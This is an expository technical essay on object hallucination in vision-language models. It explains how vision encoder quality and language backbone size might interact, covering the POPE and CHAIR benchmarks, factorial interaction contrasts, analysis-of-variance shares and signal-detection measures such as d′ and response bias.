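# How vision encoder quality and language model size interact in multimodal hallucination

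## Vision-language models, object hallucination and the two components

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. The common design joins two existing networks. An image network turns the picture into numbers, and a language model uses those numbers and the words of a question to produce the answer. Such models sometimes name things that are not in the picture, an error called hallucination, and either network could be the cause. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example how hard it can be to tell which. It uses LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model whose language model has 13 billion parameters (the trained numbers inside a network, and the usual measure of its size). Given a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs in front of her, the model produces the token "seven". It also produces "seven" when given only the text.

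So the fairy tale is enough to explain the answer, but it is less clear what happened to the picture. Six distinct figures may have reached the language model, and it may have answered "seven" anyway because of the tale. Or the figures may have blurred together into "some dwarfs", so that nothing in the input contradicted the tale. A better image network would help in the second case but might do nothing in the first. A larger language model might count better, or it might be even more likely to answer "seven".

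### From pixels to the next word

The image network, called the vision encoder, cuts the picture into square patches and computes a feature vector, a list of numbers, for each one. LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, uses a version of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. This version takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 vectors.

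A language model cannot use these vectors as they stand, because it expects vectors of its own length, laid out in its own space of word meanings. A small trained module, the projector, does the conversion. In the original LLaVA, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, it is a single matrix. If $X_v$ is the image and $g$ the encoder, then

$$Z_v = g(X_v), \qquad H_v = W \cdot Z_v,$$

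where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's features, $W$ is the projector and $H_v$ holds the "visual tokens" that go to the language model. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), on a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity, gives the sizes for a similar design: the encoder turns a 384-pixel image into 729 vectors of 1,152 numbers each, and the projector turns those into 729 visual tokens of 2,048 numbers each.

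The language model that receives them is the language backbone. In Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes it, the projected patches simply sit in the context like the embedding of any other token. The backbone then does what any language model does. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. For an answer of $L$ tokens,

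$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i}),$$

where $X_q$ is the question and $x_{<i}$ is the part of the answer already written. "Seven" is one draw from such a distribution. The image, the question and the half-finished answer all feed into it, and nothing in the arithmetic gives the image the last word.

Models differ in which parts are trained and when. Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA in two stages, keeping the encoder frozen in both. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the projector and the backbone together on 158,000 instruction-reply examples. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes this scheme as typical and notes that both stages optimise the likelihood of the correct text. This matters for hallucination because, when the preceding words already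 make the next word nearly certain, the training loss is close to zero whatever the image contributes, so training does little to tie that word to the image.

Developers of some newer models unfreeze every component. Qwen (2025) starts by training only Qwen3-VL's projector (which it calls a merger), as usual, but then trains the encoder, projector and backbone together on about a trillion tokens. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three intermediate depths of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the backbone, so the visual tokens at the input are not the only way image information reaches the backbone. Its two smallest versions, with backbones of 2 and 4 billion parameters, use a smaller encoder (300 million parameters instead of 400 million), so comparing the 4-billion model with the 8-billion one means comparing different encoders as well as different backbones.

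### Hallucination, grounding and the language prior

Here, object hallucination means stating that an object is in an image when it is not. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, divide the wider field into errors of category (the object is absent or is something else), attribute (its colour or shape is wrong) and relation (it is behind the table, not on it). They classify miscounting as an attribute error. The example of the six dwarfs is therefore borderline, because the picture does contain dwarfs, but not seven. A clearer case comes from *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024), where Gemini Pro reported seven dwarfs in a picture of Snow White alone with an apple. GPT-4 and LLaVA both correctly answered that no dwarfs were visible. Leaving out an object that is present is a different failure, which the usual hallucination scores are not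 designed to measure.

Grounding means linking words to the part of the image that supports them. Researchers usually test it by describing an object and asking for a box around it. Suppose a photograph shows a dog at one end of a sofa and a brown cushion at the other. A model correctly answers that there is a dog, but when asked to box the dog, it draws the box around the cushion. It has not hallucinated an object, but its grounding is wrong, and a yes/no test would miss the error. Grounding and the ability to detect whether an object is present also don't always improve together in training. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on RefCOCO, a collection of described objects with their locations, made a model less accurate at identifying whether objects were present.

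The language prior describes which answers the backbone would favour from the text alone. It is the distribution $p(y \mid x)$ for an answer $y$ given the text $x$. When the image $v$ is also present, the distribution becomes $p(y \mid v, x)$. Removing the image, as Ren and colleagues did with Snow White, is a direct way to measure the prior.

The idea predates today's models. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the previous words alone, then checked which model's predictions a captioning system's mistakes resembled. One system described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork", although there was no fork. The image-only model had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model had ranked "fork" first.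 Among the systems they compared, those that hallucinated more tended to make mistakes that resembled the text-only model's predictions.

*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) changes the prior while keeping the image fixed, by rewording the text around a question without changing its meaning. In one case, the rewording cut the text-only probability of "Porsche" from above 0.9999 to less than one in a million, and the model's answer changed from "Porsche" to "white", though the correct answer stayed the same. Text that reinforces the prior can also lower accuracy. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests leg counting on images of animals that may have an unnatural number of legs. Accuracy fell from 33.0% to 28.9% when a sentence before the question gave the animal's usual number.

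The prior is most of what a language model knows, and it is usually right, so it is not a defect in itself. Snow White, for example, usually does appear with seven dwarfs. The problem is override, in which the model's answer follows the prior even though the model has registered contrary visual evidence. An answer that matches the prior may be an override, or it may be a sensible guess by a backbone that received no better information from the encoder, and the output looks the same in both cases. Ren and colleagues mainly blame the language side, but the Snow White picture alone could not establish that.

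### Two ways to count invented objects

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation. POPE consists of six yes/no questions for each of 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection in which people have labelled the objects. Each question has the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three are about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, so a model that always answers yes gets half of them right.

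The absent objects come in three grades of difficulty:

- Random: any object that is not in the picture.
- Popular: the objects most frequent in the whole collection, among those missing from this picture.
- Adversarial: the objects that most often appear together with what *is* in the picture. For a desk with a laptop and a mouse but no keyboard, the question would be about a keyboard.

Li and colleagues based the grades on what they had found in free descriptions. For the four models they analysed, roughly half of the invented objects in an image were among the ten most common objects in MSCOCO. The popular and adversarial questions therefore ask about objects that the prior makes models most likely to invent. Scores are usually accuracy or F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that get a "yes". An extended version has 27,000 questions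 about pictures from three collections, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still includes POPE among its tests.

CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues, lets the model describe the picture freely and then checks the description. It has two scores, one per object mentioned and one per caption:

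$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

Lower is better for both $\text{CHAIR}_I$ and $\text{CHAIR}_S$. In one example from the paper, the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" describes a picture with no bench. One of the three objects it mentions is invented, so its $\text{CHAIR}_I$ is 0.33 and its $\text{CHAIR}_S$ is 1. CHAIR counts only the 80 kinds of object labelled in MSCOCO, maps synonyms onto them ("player" becomes "person"), and treats an object as real if it appears in either the picture's labels or its human-written captions.

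The CHAIR score depends a good deal on how much the model writes. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its average caption grew from 64 words to 91 and its $\text{CHAIR}_I$ rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. The wording also changed the models' ranking, with LLaVA slightly better than MultiModal-GPT on one prompt and slightly worse on the other. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens, a much harder test than a one-line caption.

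POPE and CHAIR can rank models differently on hallucination. *HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on both benchmarks and on CCEval, its own caption test. In CCEval, every model writes roughly 100 words about each of 100 pictures, and GPT-4 identifies the invented objects.

| Model | POPE, adversarial: accuracy | CHAIR: captions with an invented object | CHAIR: objects named per caption | CCEval: captions with an invented object |
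|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 57.1% | 24.1% | 3.7 | 72% |
| LLaVA-13B | 63.9% | 60.6% | 7.6 | 79% |
| Shikra-7B | 82.9% | 59.1% | 7.5 | 83% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 72.1% | 1.4% | 0.8 | 72% |

Shikra is far ahead on the yes/no questions but last on the detailed captions. LLaVA-7B is last on the questions and ties for first on the captions. With only 100 pictures, the gap between 72% and 83% could be partly luck, but luck is less likely to explain the disappearance of a 26-point lead.

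The two tests measure different things. A yes/no question names the object, and a model biased toward agreeing will say yes. LLaVA-7B said yes to 87% of the adversarial questions, which sharply lowers its score whether or not it would have mentioned those objects unprompted. In a caption, the model selects which objects to mention, so it can avoid errors by mentioning few. InstructBLIP got its 1.4% this way, naming fewer than one object per caption. In a long caption, each word becomes context for the next, so the prior is conditioned on more and more text while the image stays the same.

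Li and colleagues found that, within a single model, answers about whether objects are present agree with captions. Of 1,303 objects whose presence InstructBLIP denied, none appeared in its captions. For MiniGPT-4, 5 of 1,445 did. A model can still rank differently on the two tests, so a new encoder that lowers hallucination on one has to be checked separately on the other.

### How the two components might combine

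The diminishing-returns claim is that encoder improvements reduce hallucination less as the language backbone grows. The intuition is that a large backbone can already make up for a mediocre encoder. For example, it can infer that a vague grey lump beside a keyboard and monitor is probably a mouse. A better encoder would then mostly supply what the backbone had already inferred. A small backbone would gain more from the better encoder because it is worse at such inferences.

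According to the override claim, larger language backbones override visual evidence more often because their language priors are stronger. For example, a model trained on more text would assign a higher probability to Snow White having seven dwarfs, so the same visual tokens would have a stronger prior to outweigh. Ren and colleagues suggest that models fall back on text-based predictions as a "safety net" when the input is ambiguous. Li and colleagues also reported early results that gave the claim some support. LLaVA put an invented object in 32.7% of its captions, compared with 13.0% for OSCAR, a much smaller captioning model that predates large language backbones. But the two systems differ in nearly everything, including training data, and Li and colleagues themselves suspected that the instruction data was the cause.

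The opposite claim, complementarity, is that encoder improvements help larger language backbones more, because larger backbones can use more of the detail a good encoder provides. An encoder may keep six small figures distinct, but the backbone still has to pick them out among hundreds of visual tokens, connect them with the word "dwarfs" and count them. If a small backbone can't do this, a better encoder won't help it.

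Zhai and colleagues' account of training could support either of the last two intuitions. When the encoder can make out an object mentioned in a training caption, the model learns to link the word to the image; otherwise it learns to link the word to other words, and later guesses from those links. A larger backbone plausibly learns both kinds of link better, which would mean more fluent guessing with a poor encoder and better reading of the image with a good one.

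Diminishing returns and complementarity cannot both hold for the same models and the same test, because the benefit of a better encoder would have to both shrink and grow as the backbone gets larger. Override is a claim about why errors happen and is compatible with either. If large backbones ignore the image, a better encoder does not help them, and returns diminish. But if overcoming a strong prior takes clearer evidence, the largest backbones need the better encoder most.

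## Main effects, simple effects and interactions

The diminishing-returns and complementarity claims are both about how the benefit of a better encoder changes with the size of the backbone. Testing them takes at least four models, made by joining each of two encoders to each of two backbones. An experiment that trains and tests every combination has a crossed design, and each combination is a cell. The table below uses invented rates to keep the arithmetic simple. Each rate is the percentage of answers that contain a hallucinated object, so lower is better.

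| Invented hallucination rates | Small backbone | Large backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encoder | 30% | 20% |
| Strong encoder | 20% | 22% |

A simple effect is the change in score from swapping one component while the other stays at a stated level. With the small backbone, the strong encoder cuts the hallucination rate from 30% to 20%, a simple effect of −10 points. With the large backbone, it raises the rate from 20% to 22%, an effect of +2 points. The main effect of the encoder is the average of these simple effects, −4 points, although neither model in the table changes by that amount.

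The interaction contrast is the difference between two simple effects. Write $y_{ij}$ for the rate with encoder $i$ (1 weak, 2 strong) and backbone $j$ (1 small, 2 large). Then the contrast is

$$(y_{22}-y_{12})-(y_{21}-y_{11}) = 2-(-10) = 12.$$

The interaction would be zero if the components' effects added up. Calculating it from the backbone's simple effects also gives 12, because the calculation uses the same four rates with the same signs. "The large backbone spoils the good encoder" and "the good encoder spoils the large backbone" therefore describe the same number, and the table gives no reason to prefer either description.

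Frank Yates set out these definitions in 1935 for field experiments at Rothamsted, an English agricultural station (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026, *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*). He halved the contrast, which would make the interaction 6 here. Each simple effect is then the main effect plus or minus the interaction: −4 − 6 = −10 and −4 + 6 = +2. In regression software, the interaction coefficient is 12 if the analyst codes the levels of each component as 0 and 1, and 3 if the codes are −1 and +1. The interaction in the same table can therefore be correctly reported as 12, 6 or 3, depending on the convention.

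### One upgrade at a time

Suppose a team has the model with the weak encoder and the small backbone. Switching to the strong encoder lowers its hallucination rate by 10 points. Switching to the large backbone instead also lowers it by 10 points. Adding the two reductions, the team expects a rate of 10% with both upgrades, but the actual rate is 22%. The 12-point difference is the interaction contrast, and further testing of the first three models could not have revealed it.

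Walwyn and colleagues give a real table of this shape, from a trial of text messages for people trying to stop smoking. A month later, 41% of smokers who received neither of two types of message reported being abstinent, compared with 43% of those who received either type alone and 31% of those who received both. Adding the separate gains would have predicted 45% for both together. The main effect of each type is −5 percentage points, even though neither type lowered reported abstinence when sent alone. The 2-point gains could easily be chance, but the interaction was statistically significant.

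Statisticians have disagreed since 1935 about which of these effects an experimenter should want to measure. Jerzy Neyman held that experimenters want simple effects, and that crossed experiments usually measure them too imprecisely. He gave a theoretical example in which a real interaction went undetected even though the main effects were quite different from the simple ones. Yates replied that nobody had claimed main and simple effects were identical, and that only a crossed experiment can detect an interaction. Two years later he wrote that an experimenter who studies one factor and guesses at the others "is merely emulating the tactics of an ostrich". Both arguments seem to hold for vision-language models, which suggests training crossed combinations of vision encoder and language model, as Yates recommended, and then examining the simple effects, as Neyman wanted.

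### Dividing the credit

Upgrading both the encoder and the backbone lowers the hallucination rate from 30% to 22%, but how much of that 8-point improvement is attributed to the encoder depends on the order of the upgrades. If the developer upgrades the encoder first, the rate falls by 10 points, and the backbone upgrade then raises it by 2. In the reverse order, the backbone upgrade produces the 10-point drop and the encoder upgrade produces the 2-point rise.

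One solution is to average each component's effect over the possible orders. This gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Each component gets (−10 + 2)/2 = −4, and the two shares add up to the full −8. With two components at two levels each, the Shapley value equals the main effect, and the two main effects always add up to the difference between the cell with both upgrades and the cell with neither.

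Although the Shapley values add up to the correct total, a developer can't use the encoder's value of −4 to predict how a new encoder will affect a particular model. Consider a second invented table, with rates of 30%, 26%, 26% and 22% in the same cells. It has the same starting point, end point and Shapley values as the original table, but upgrading either component lowers the rate by 4 percentage points, whichever is upgraded first. In the original table, a developer who already has the large backbone would get more hallucinations by upgrading the encoder.

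In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) doubted that such questions about credit have answers. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, one can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to measure each man's share of the work by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, but an encoder and a backbone look much more like mortar and bricks than like two bricklayers, because a model needs both to answer questions about an image.

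### Shares of variance

With more encoders and backbones there are many simple effects to keep track of, and analysis of variance offers to compress them. It splits each rate into four parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + g_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all cells, $a_i$ is the average for encoder $i$ minus $\mu$, $b_j$ is the same for backbone $j$, and $g_{ij}$ is the remainder. In the original invented table, $\mu$ is 23. The weak encoder has $a = +2$ and the strong one has $a = -2$. The two backbones likewise have $b = +2$ and $b = -2$. The remainders are +3 or −3, so the 30% cell is 23 + 2 + 2 + 3.

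Squaring each part and adding over all cells gives the sums of squares. For $I$ encoders and $J$ backbones, with one score per cell,

$$SS_{\text{enc}} = J\sum_i a_i^2, \qquad SS_{\text{back}} = I\sum_j b_j^2, \qquad SS_{\text{int}} = \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}^2.$$

The table gives 16, 16 and 36, which add up to 68. So the encoder "explains" a bit under a quarter of the variance, the backbone the same, and the interaction slightly more than half.

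The estimated interaction may include noise. In Gelman's example, five treatments are each measured once at eight airports, so the interaction becomes part of the error term. An experiment that trains each pair of components only once has the same problem, because $g_{ij}$ then includes both any real interaction and random variation between training runs.

A more serious problem with treating the shares as facts about encoders and backbones is that they depend on which models are compared, even with perfect measurement. Adding a third, very poor encoder to the invented table, with rates of 60% on the small backbone and 50% on the large one, raises the encoder's share of the variance from 24% to 93%. The backbone's share falls to 4% and the interaction's to 3%. The original four rates are unchanged, and the strong encoder still makes the large backbone worse, yet someone could now truthfully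 write that encoder choice explains nearly all of the variance and that the interaction is negligible.

Lewontin called the method a "local analysis" for this reason. He drew the trait produced by each genotype as a line across a range of environments. Where two lines cross, the analysis can find a large genetic effect or none, depending on which environments are common in the population. The fruit-fly data he reproduced contain such crossings, with genetic strains changing rank in larval survival repeatedly across three temperatures. He also pointed out that holding one cause fixed can increase the total variance, although people often describe a cause's share of the variance as the part that would disappear if that cause were fixed. In the invented table, the four rates have a variance of 17, but with the backbone fixed at "small", only 30% and 20% remain, and their variance is 25.

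Sampling more encoders would not automatically help, because researchers choose encoders for their popularity or availability rather than at random. Nelder (1977), in *A Reformulation of Linear Models*, notes that when an experimenter picks levels non-randomly, inferences hold only for those levels. Northcott, who extends Lewontin's critique, concludes that analysis of variance is ill-suited to measuring the relative strength of causes. Lewontin allowed one exception, which is when effects are additive. The difference between two encoders is then the same on every backbone, so it doesn't matter which backbones were sampled. Adding a terrible encoder would still change the shares of variance, but the underlying differences would carry over to new combinations.

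### Four patterns and the three claims

The simple effects are more informative than any of these summaries. With two backbones, they can form four patterns. The numbers are again invented, and in every row the strong encoder helps the small backbone by 10 points.

| Pattern | Encoder effect, small backbone | Encoder effect, large backbone | Interaction contrast | Claim it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
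| Additive | −10 | −10 | 0 | Neither diminishing returns nor complementarity |
| Shrinking | −10 | −4 | +6 | Diminishing returns |
| Growing | −10 | −16 | −6 | Complementarity |
| Sign-reversing | −10 | +2 | +12 | Diminishing returns, carried past zero |

The signs in the table are for error rates. On POPE accuracy, where higher is better, a positive contrast would favour complementarity. A reversal can also run in the other direction. If a better encoder increased errors with a small backbone and reduced them with a large one, that would be an extreme case of complementarity. Both claims are about a trend as the backbone grows, so comparing two sizes tests only one step. Encoder effects of −10, −2 and −6 on backbones of increasing size would fit neither claim.

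Medicine has examples of both additive and sign-reversing patterns. Walwyn and colleagues describe ISIS-2, a trial that gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks a clot-dissolving drug, aspirin, both or neither. The effects on vascular deaths appeared to be additive, so the investigators could use every patient to estimate the effect of each drug. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) reports a reversal from a large British study of women. Among women of normal weight or below, those who had used one type of hormone-replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who had not. The ratio was 1.07 among overweight women and 0.67 among obese women. Averaging the three groups would give a ratio close to 1, meaning no effect, even though the treatment was associated with clearly higher risk in the first group and clearly lower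 risk in the last.

Whether an interaction shrinks the benefit of a better encoder or reverses it affects which models a developer should upgrade. If a better encoder helps every backbone, but some more than others, a developer with a limited budget should first upgrade the models that gain most, then the rest when there is money. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) makes the same point with a drug. If 100 doses might cure three extra people in one group and six in another, a scarce supply should go to the second group. With a reversal, the better encoder makes some models worse, so even a developer with unlimited money should not upgrade those. A change of scoring scale can sometimes make a shrinking pattern additive, but it cannot remove a reversal.

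The override claim is compatible with both the shrinking and the growing pattern, so it doesn't correspond to any one row. Even the original invented table, which seems made for the override claim, is ambiguous. Replacing the small backbone with the large one helps by 10 points with the weak encoder and hurts by 2 with the strong one. This may be because a strong prior is a good substitute for blurred features but a bad one for sharp features, or the training of the fourth model may have gone badly.

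The override claim is distinctive because it also predicts where the errors fall. They should be concentrated on pictures that contradict the prior, such as a desk with a laptop and a mouse but no keyboard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 questions ask about absent objects. For 50 of them the prior favours the correct "no" (an elephant on the desk), and for the other 50 it favours a wrong "yes" (the keyboard). With the strong encoder, the small backbone wrongly answers yes 20 times, 10 in each half. The large backbone does so 22 times, 2 in the first half and 20 in the second. The overall error rates differ by only 2 points, but errors on prior-contradicting pictures have doubled, while the other errors have fallen from 10 to 2.

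A split like this would be decent evidence that the larger backbone relies more on its prior. It would not show that the prior overrides the visual evidence, because the features may have been unclear and the backbone's output a reasonable guess.

### When an average is enough

Main effects are still useful, but the interaction should come first in the reasoning, which is roughly the marginality principle. In Nelder's terms, the main effects of two factors are marginal to their interaction, meaning that they are averages over the same table of cells that the interaction describes. A model with an interaction term should therefore keep both main effects. Nelder also objected to testing whether a main effect is zero while assuming that the interaction exists. He considered models with a real interaction and null main effects to be "of no practical interest", and he complained that a very widely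 used program of the time printed the corresponding sums of squares anyway because of constraints it placed on the parameters.

The invented table shows why such a test would be odd. Suppose a share $w$ of the backbones in use are small and the rest are large. The average effect of the strong encoder is then

$$-10w + 2(1-w) = 2 - 12w.$$

The encoder's main effect is −4 with equal numbers of small and large language models, −7 if three quarters are small, and zero if one in six is small. In that last case, the absence of a main effect would reflect the mix of language models people happen to use. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines a main effect only for a stated set of weights on the levels of the other factors.

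So a main effect is a fair summary when the simple effects are similar, because then the weights hardly matter. Berrington de González and Cox add that an effect is easier to generalise when it stays stable across the levels of another factor. Their counterexample is coffee and Parkinson's disease. Among men, heavy coffee drinkers had about a third of the risk of non-drinkers (a ratio of 0.34), but among women there was no sign of a benefit (1.09), and they call a combined figure meaningless.

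A main effect can also be the right number to use when the interaction is large, if someone needs to know the average itself. Suppose a company must ship one encoder to all its customers, half of whom run the small backbone and half the large. If both groups ask equally many questions, the strong encoder lowers the company's overall hallucination rate by 4 points, and the company should base its decision on that figure, even though half of its customers end up slightly worse off. Walwyn and colleagues cite a similar condition from clinical trials, where main effects are useful if the range of treatments in the trial reflects the range in medical practice. The two backbones in a research paper would rarely reflect the range that any particular person or company uses.

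Averaging is acceptable in a third case, when a factor's individual levels are not of interest. In a drug trial run at many hospitals, the hospital may affect the results, but the aim is to learn about the drug. Berrington de González and Cox accept an average if no explanation for the differences between hospitals can be found and the analyst treats them as random, which usually widens the margin of error. Repeated training runs with different random starting values are a natural equivalent for vision-language models. Backbone size does not fit this case if the aim is to learn whether size changes the value of a good encoder.

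The safest practice is to publish the score for every cell. *A Tutorial on Interaction* shows why with data on asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos multiplied the risk by 6.09 in non-smokers and by 4.74 in smokers. Exposed smokers had about 41 times the risk of people with neither exposure, but a reader given only the first two ratios might think they were at lower risk than exposed non-smokers. Likewise, readers of a paper that reported only "−10 points on the small backbone, +2 on the large" could not tell which of the four models hallucinates least.

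## When a measured interaction comes from the score or from chance

Publishing every cell lets readers work out the simple effects. But whether those effects differ depends partly on the unit of the score, so an interaction that looks clear in percentage points can vanish in another unit. An interaction can also be an accident of the labels, the software that reads the answers, the questions or a particular training run.

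### Why percentage points can show diminishing returns

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use for yes/no tasks like POPE's, assumes that each question produces some evidence that the object is present. The amount varies across questions but tends to be higher when the object is there. The model answers yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence when the object is present and the average when it is absent, in standard deviations. If the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread in both cases, and the threshold is halfway between the two averages, accuracy on a balanced test is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

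In this hypothetical example, the two components' effects on d′ are exactly additive. The model with neither upgrade has a d′ of 1.0, the strong encoder adds 0.5, and the large backbone adds 1.0.

| | Small backbone | Large backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encoder | d′ = 1.0, accuracy 69.1% | d′ = 2.0, accuracy 84.1% |
| Strong encoder | d′ = 1.5, accuracy 77.3% | d′ = 2.5, accuracy 89.4% |
| Gain from the encoder | 0.5, or 8.2 points | 0.5, or 5.3 points |

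The interaction contrast is zero in d′ but −2.9 points in accuracy because of the shape of the normal curve. When accuracy is near 70%, the evidence for many questions lies close to the threshold, so a small improvement moves many of them to the correct side. Near 90%, most are already there, so the same improvement adds less. This ceiling effect can look like diminishing returns, and it gets stronger as accuracy rises. The same encoder would add only 2.7 points to a model with a d′ of 3.0.

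The conclusion depends on the units. The strong encoder removes 27% of the small backbone's errors and 33% of the large backbone's, so a researcher reporting relative reductions could present the same four models as evidence for complementarity.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for memory experiments. He argued that a response probability is interesting only for what it reveals about some underlying quantity, so a researcher has to specify how the two are related before drawing conclusions. For vision-language models, whether the error rate matters in itself depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how many wrong answers its customers will see should use percentage points, and 5.3 fewer errors per hundred is a smaller improvement than 8.2. But the diminishing-returns claim is usually explained by saying that a large backbone has already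 inferred what a better encoder would supply. That explanation is false in the table above, because the encoder contributes exactly as much to the large backbone as to the small one on the underlying scale.

### Which interactions a new scale can remove

An increasing function of the score can stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, but it never changes the order of two scores. One such function, the log-odds, or logit, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, turns the encoder's gains of 8.2 and 5.3 points into 0.42 and 0.47, so the interaction nearly disappears and changes sign. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls interactions that depend on the scale in this way "removable".

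In a two-by-two table, rescaling the score can remove the interaction if the better encoder helps both backbones and the larger backbone helps with both encoders. The model with neither upgrade then has the worst score and the model with both has the best, so some function that stretches or squeezes the top of the scale will make the two effects additive.

Rescaling accuracy with an increasing function cannot remove a sign reversal. Suppose the large backbone scores 84% with the weak encoder and 82% with the strong one, while the small backbone scores higher with the strong encoder. Any increasing function preserves both orderings, so the two simple effects keep opposite signs and cannot become equal.

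Looking at only one component makes a reversal easy to overlook. Suppose the weak encoder gives hallucination rates of 30% on the small backbone and 20% on the large one, and the strong encoder gives 10% and 15%. Comparing encoders shows the usual shrinking benefit, with the strong encoder lowering the rate by 20 points on the small backbone and 5 on the large one. The reversal appears when comparing backbones. The larger backbone lowers the rate by 10 points with the weak encoder but raises it by 5 with the strong one, so this interaction is not removable.

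*Buy three but get only two* offers a shortcut for checking both components at once, because the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two analysis is always uninterpretable. A fair comparison requires halving the interaction contrast, as Yates did. In the d′ example, the main effects are 6.8 points for the encoder and 13.5 for the backbone, and the halved interaction is 1.4, so a change of scale could explain the interaction. In the example with the hidden reversal, the halved interaction is 7.5 points and the backbone's main effect is only 2.5, so the main effect is the one to distrust.

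### A habit of saying yes

Accuracy is an increasing function of d′ only if all the models have the same bias. The models evaluated in POPE clearly differ in bias, and a change in bias can even reverse the sign of the measured interaction.

Separating the two takes a pair of rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of present objects that get a "yes", which POPE calls recall. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of absent objects that get one. With $z$ as the inverse of Φ,

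$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The criterion $c$ is the threshold's position relative to the halfway point, and a negative $c$ means a bias towards "yes". *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses these formulas to test whether models can recognise the same individual animal in two photographs. Since $z$ is infinite at rates of 0 and 1, the paper replaces each rate $x/n$ with $(x+0.5)/(n+1)$.

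Most POPE results come without a false-alarm rate, but the benchmark is balanced, so accuracy $A$ is the average of $H$ and $1-F$. That gives

$$F = H + 1 - 2A.$$

If a paper reports the share of "yes" answers, $Y$, instead of recall, the hit rate is $H = A + Y - \tfrac{1}{2}$ and the false-alarm rate is $F = Y - A + \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $A$ is accuracy. For example, LLaVA-7B's 57.1% accuracy and 87% "yes" answers on the adversarial questions imply a hit rate of about 94% and a false-alarm rate of about 80%, which give a d′ of 0.7 and a $c$ of −1.2. With the same sensitivity and no bias, the model would have scored 64%.

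Biases of that size could easily create an interaction. Suppose training also left the model with both upgrades from the first table (d′ = 2.5) inclined to say yes, with $c = -0.8$. Its hit rate would rise to 98.0% and its false-alarm rate to 32.6%, so its accuracy would fall to 82.7%, below the 84.1% of the large backbone with the weak encoder. The better encoder would then appear to harm the large backbone, even though the effects on sensitivity are still exactly additive.

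Released models show similar differences. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) gives hits and false alarms for 17 models, including two sizes of the MPO variant of InternVL2.5, an open family of vision-language models. On adversarial questions, the 8-billion-parameter version is 84.0% accurate and the 26-billion-parameter version is 81.1% accurate. The d′ values calculated from their counts are 2.13 and 2.16. The larger model is just as good at telling present from absent objects but says yes more readily ($c$ is −0.66, compared with −0.38).

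*HallusionBench* (2023) measures yes-bias more simply, as the share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. This difference shrinks as sensitivity improves, because a model that is nearly always right can give few wrong "yes" answers. With $c$ fixed at −0.8, it falls from 26 points at a d′ of 1.0 to 15 points at 2.5. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that the encoder or backbone reduced bias.

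d′ has assumptions of its own. Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction Effects on Common Measures of Sensitivity*, compare it with a threshold theory in which an observer either detects the true state of affairs or guesses. If that theory is right, the natural measure of sensitivity is $H - F$. Accuracy on a balanced test is a linear function of this difference, so percentage points would be the right unit after all, and the −2.9-point contrast would be a real interaction in sensitivity. In their simulations, analysing data with the wrong measure could produce spurious interactions or hide real ones, even when bias was the same in every condition.

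As the threshold for answering "yes" moves, signal detection theory predicts that a plot of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate will be a curve, while the threshold theory predicts a straight line. Experimenters can easily test this on a vision-language model by varying the threshold applied to the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". Without such a test, an interaction is more trustworthy if it appears in both d′ and $H - F$ than if it appears in only one.

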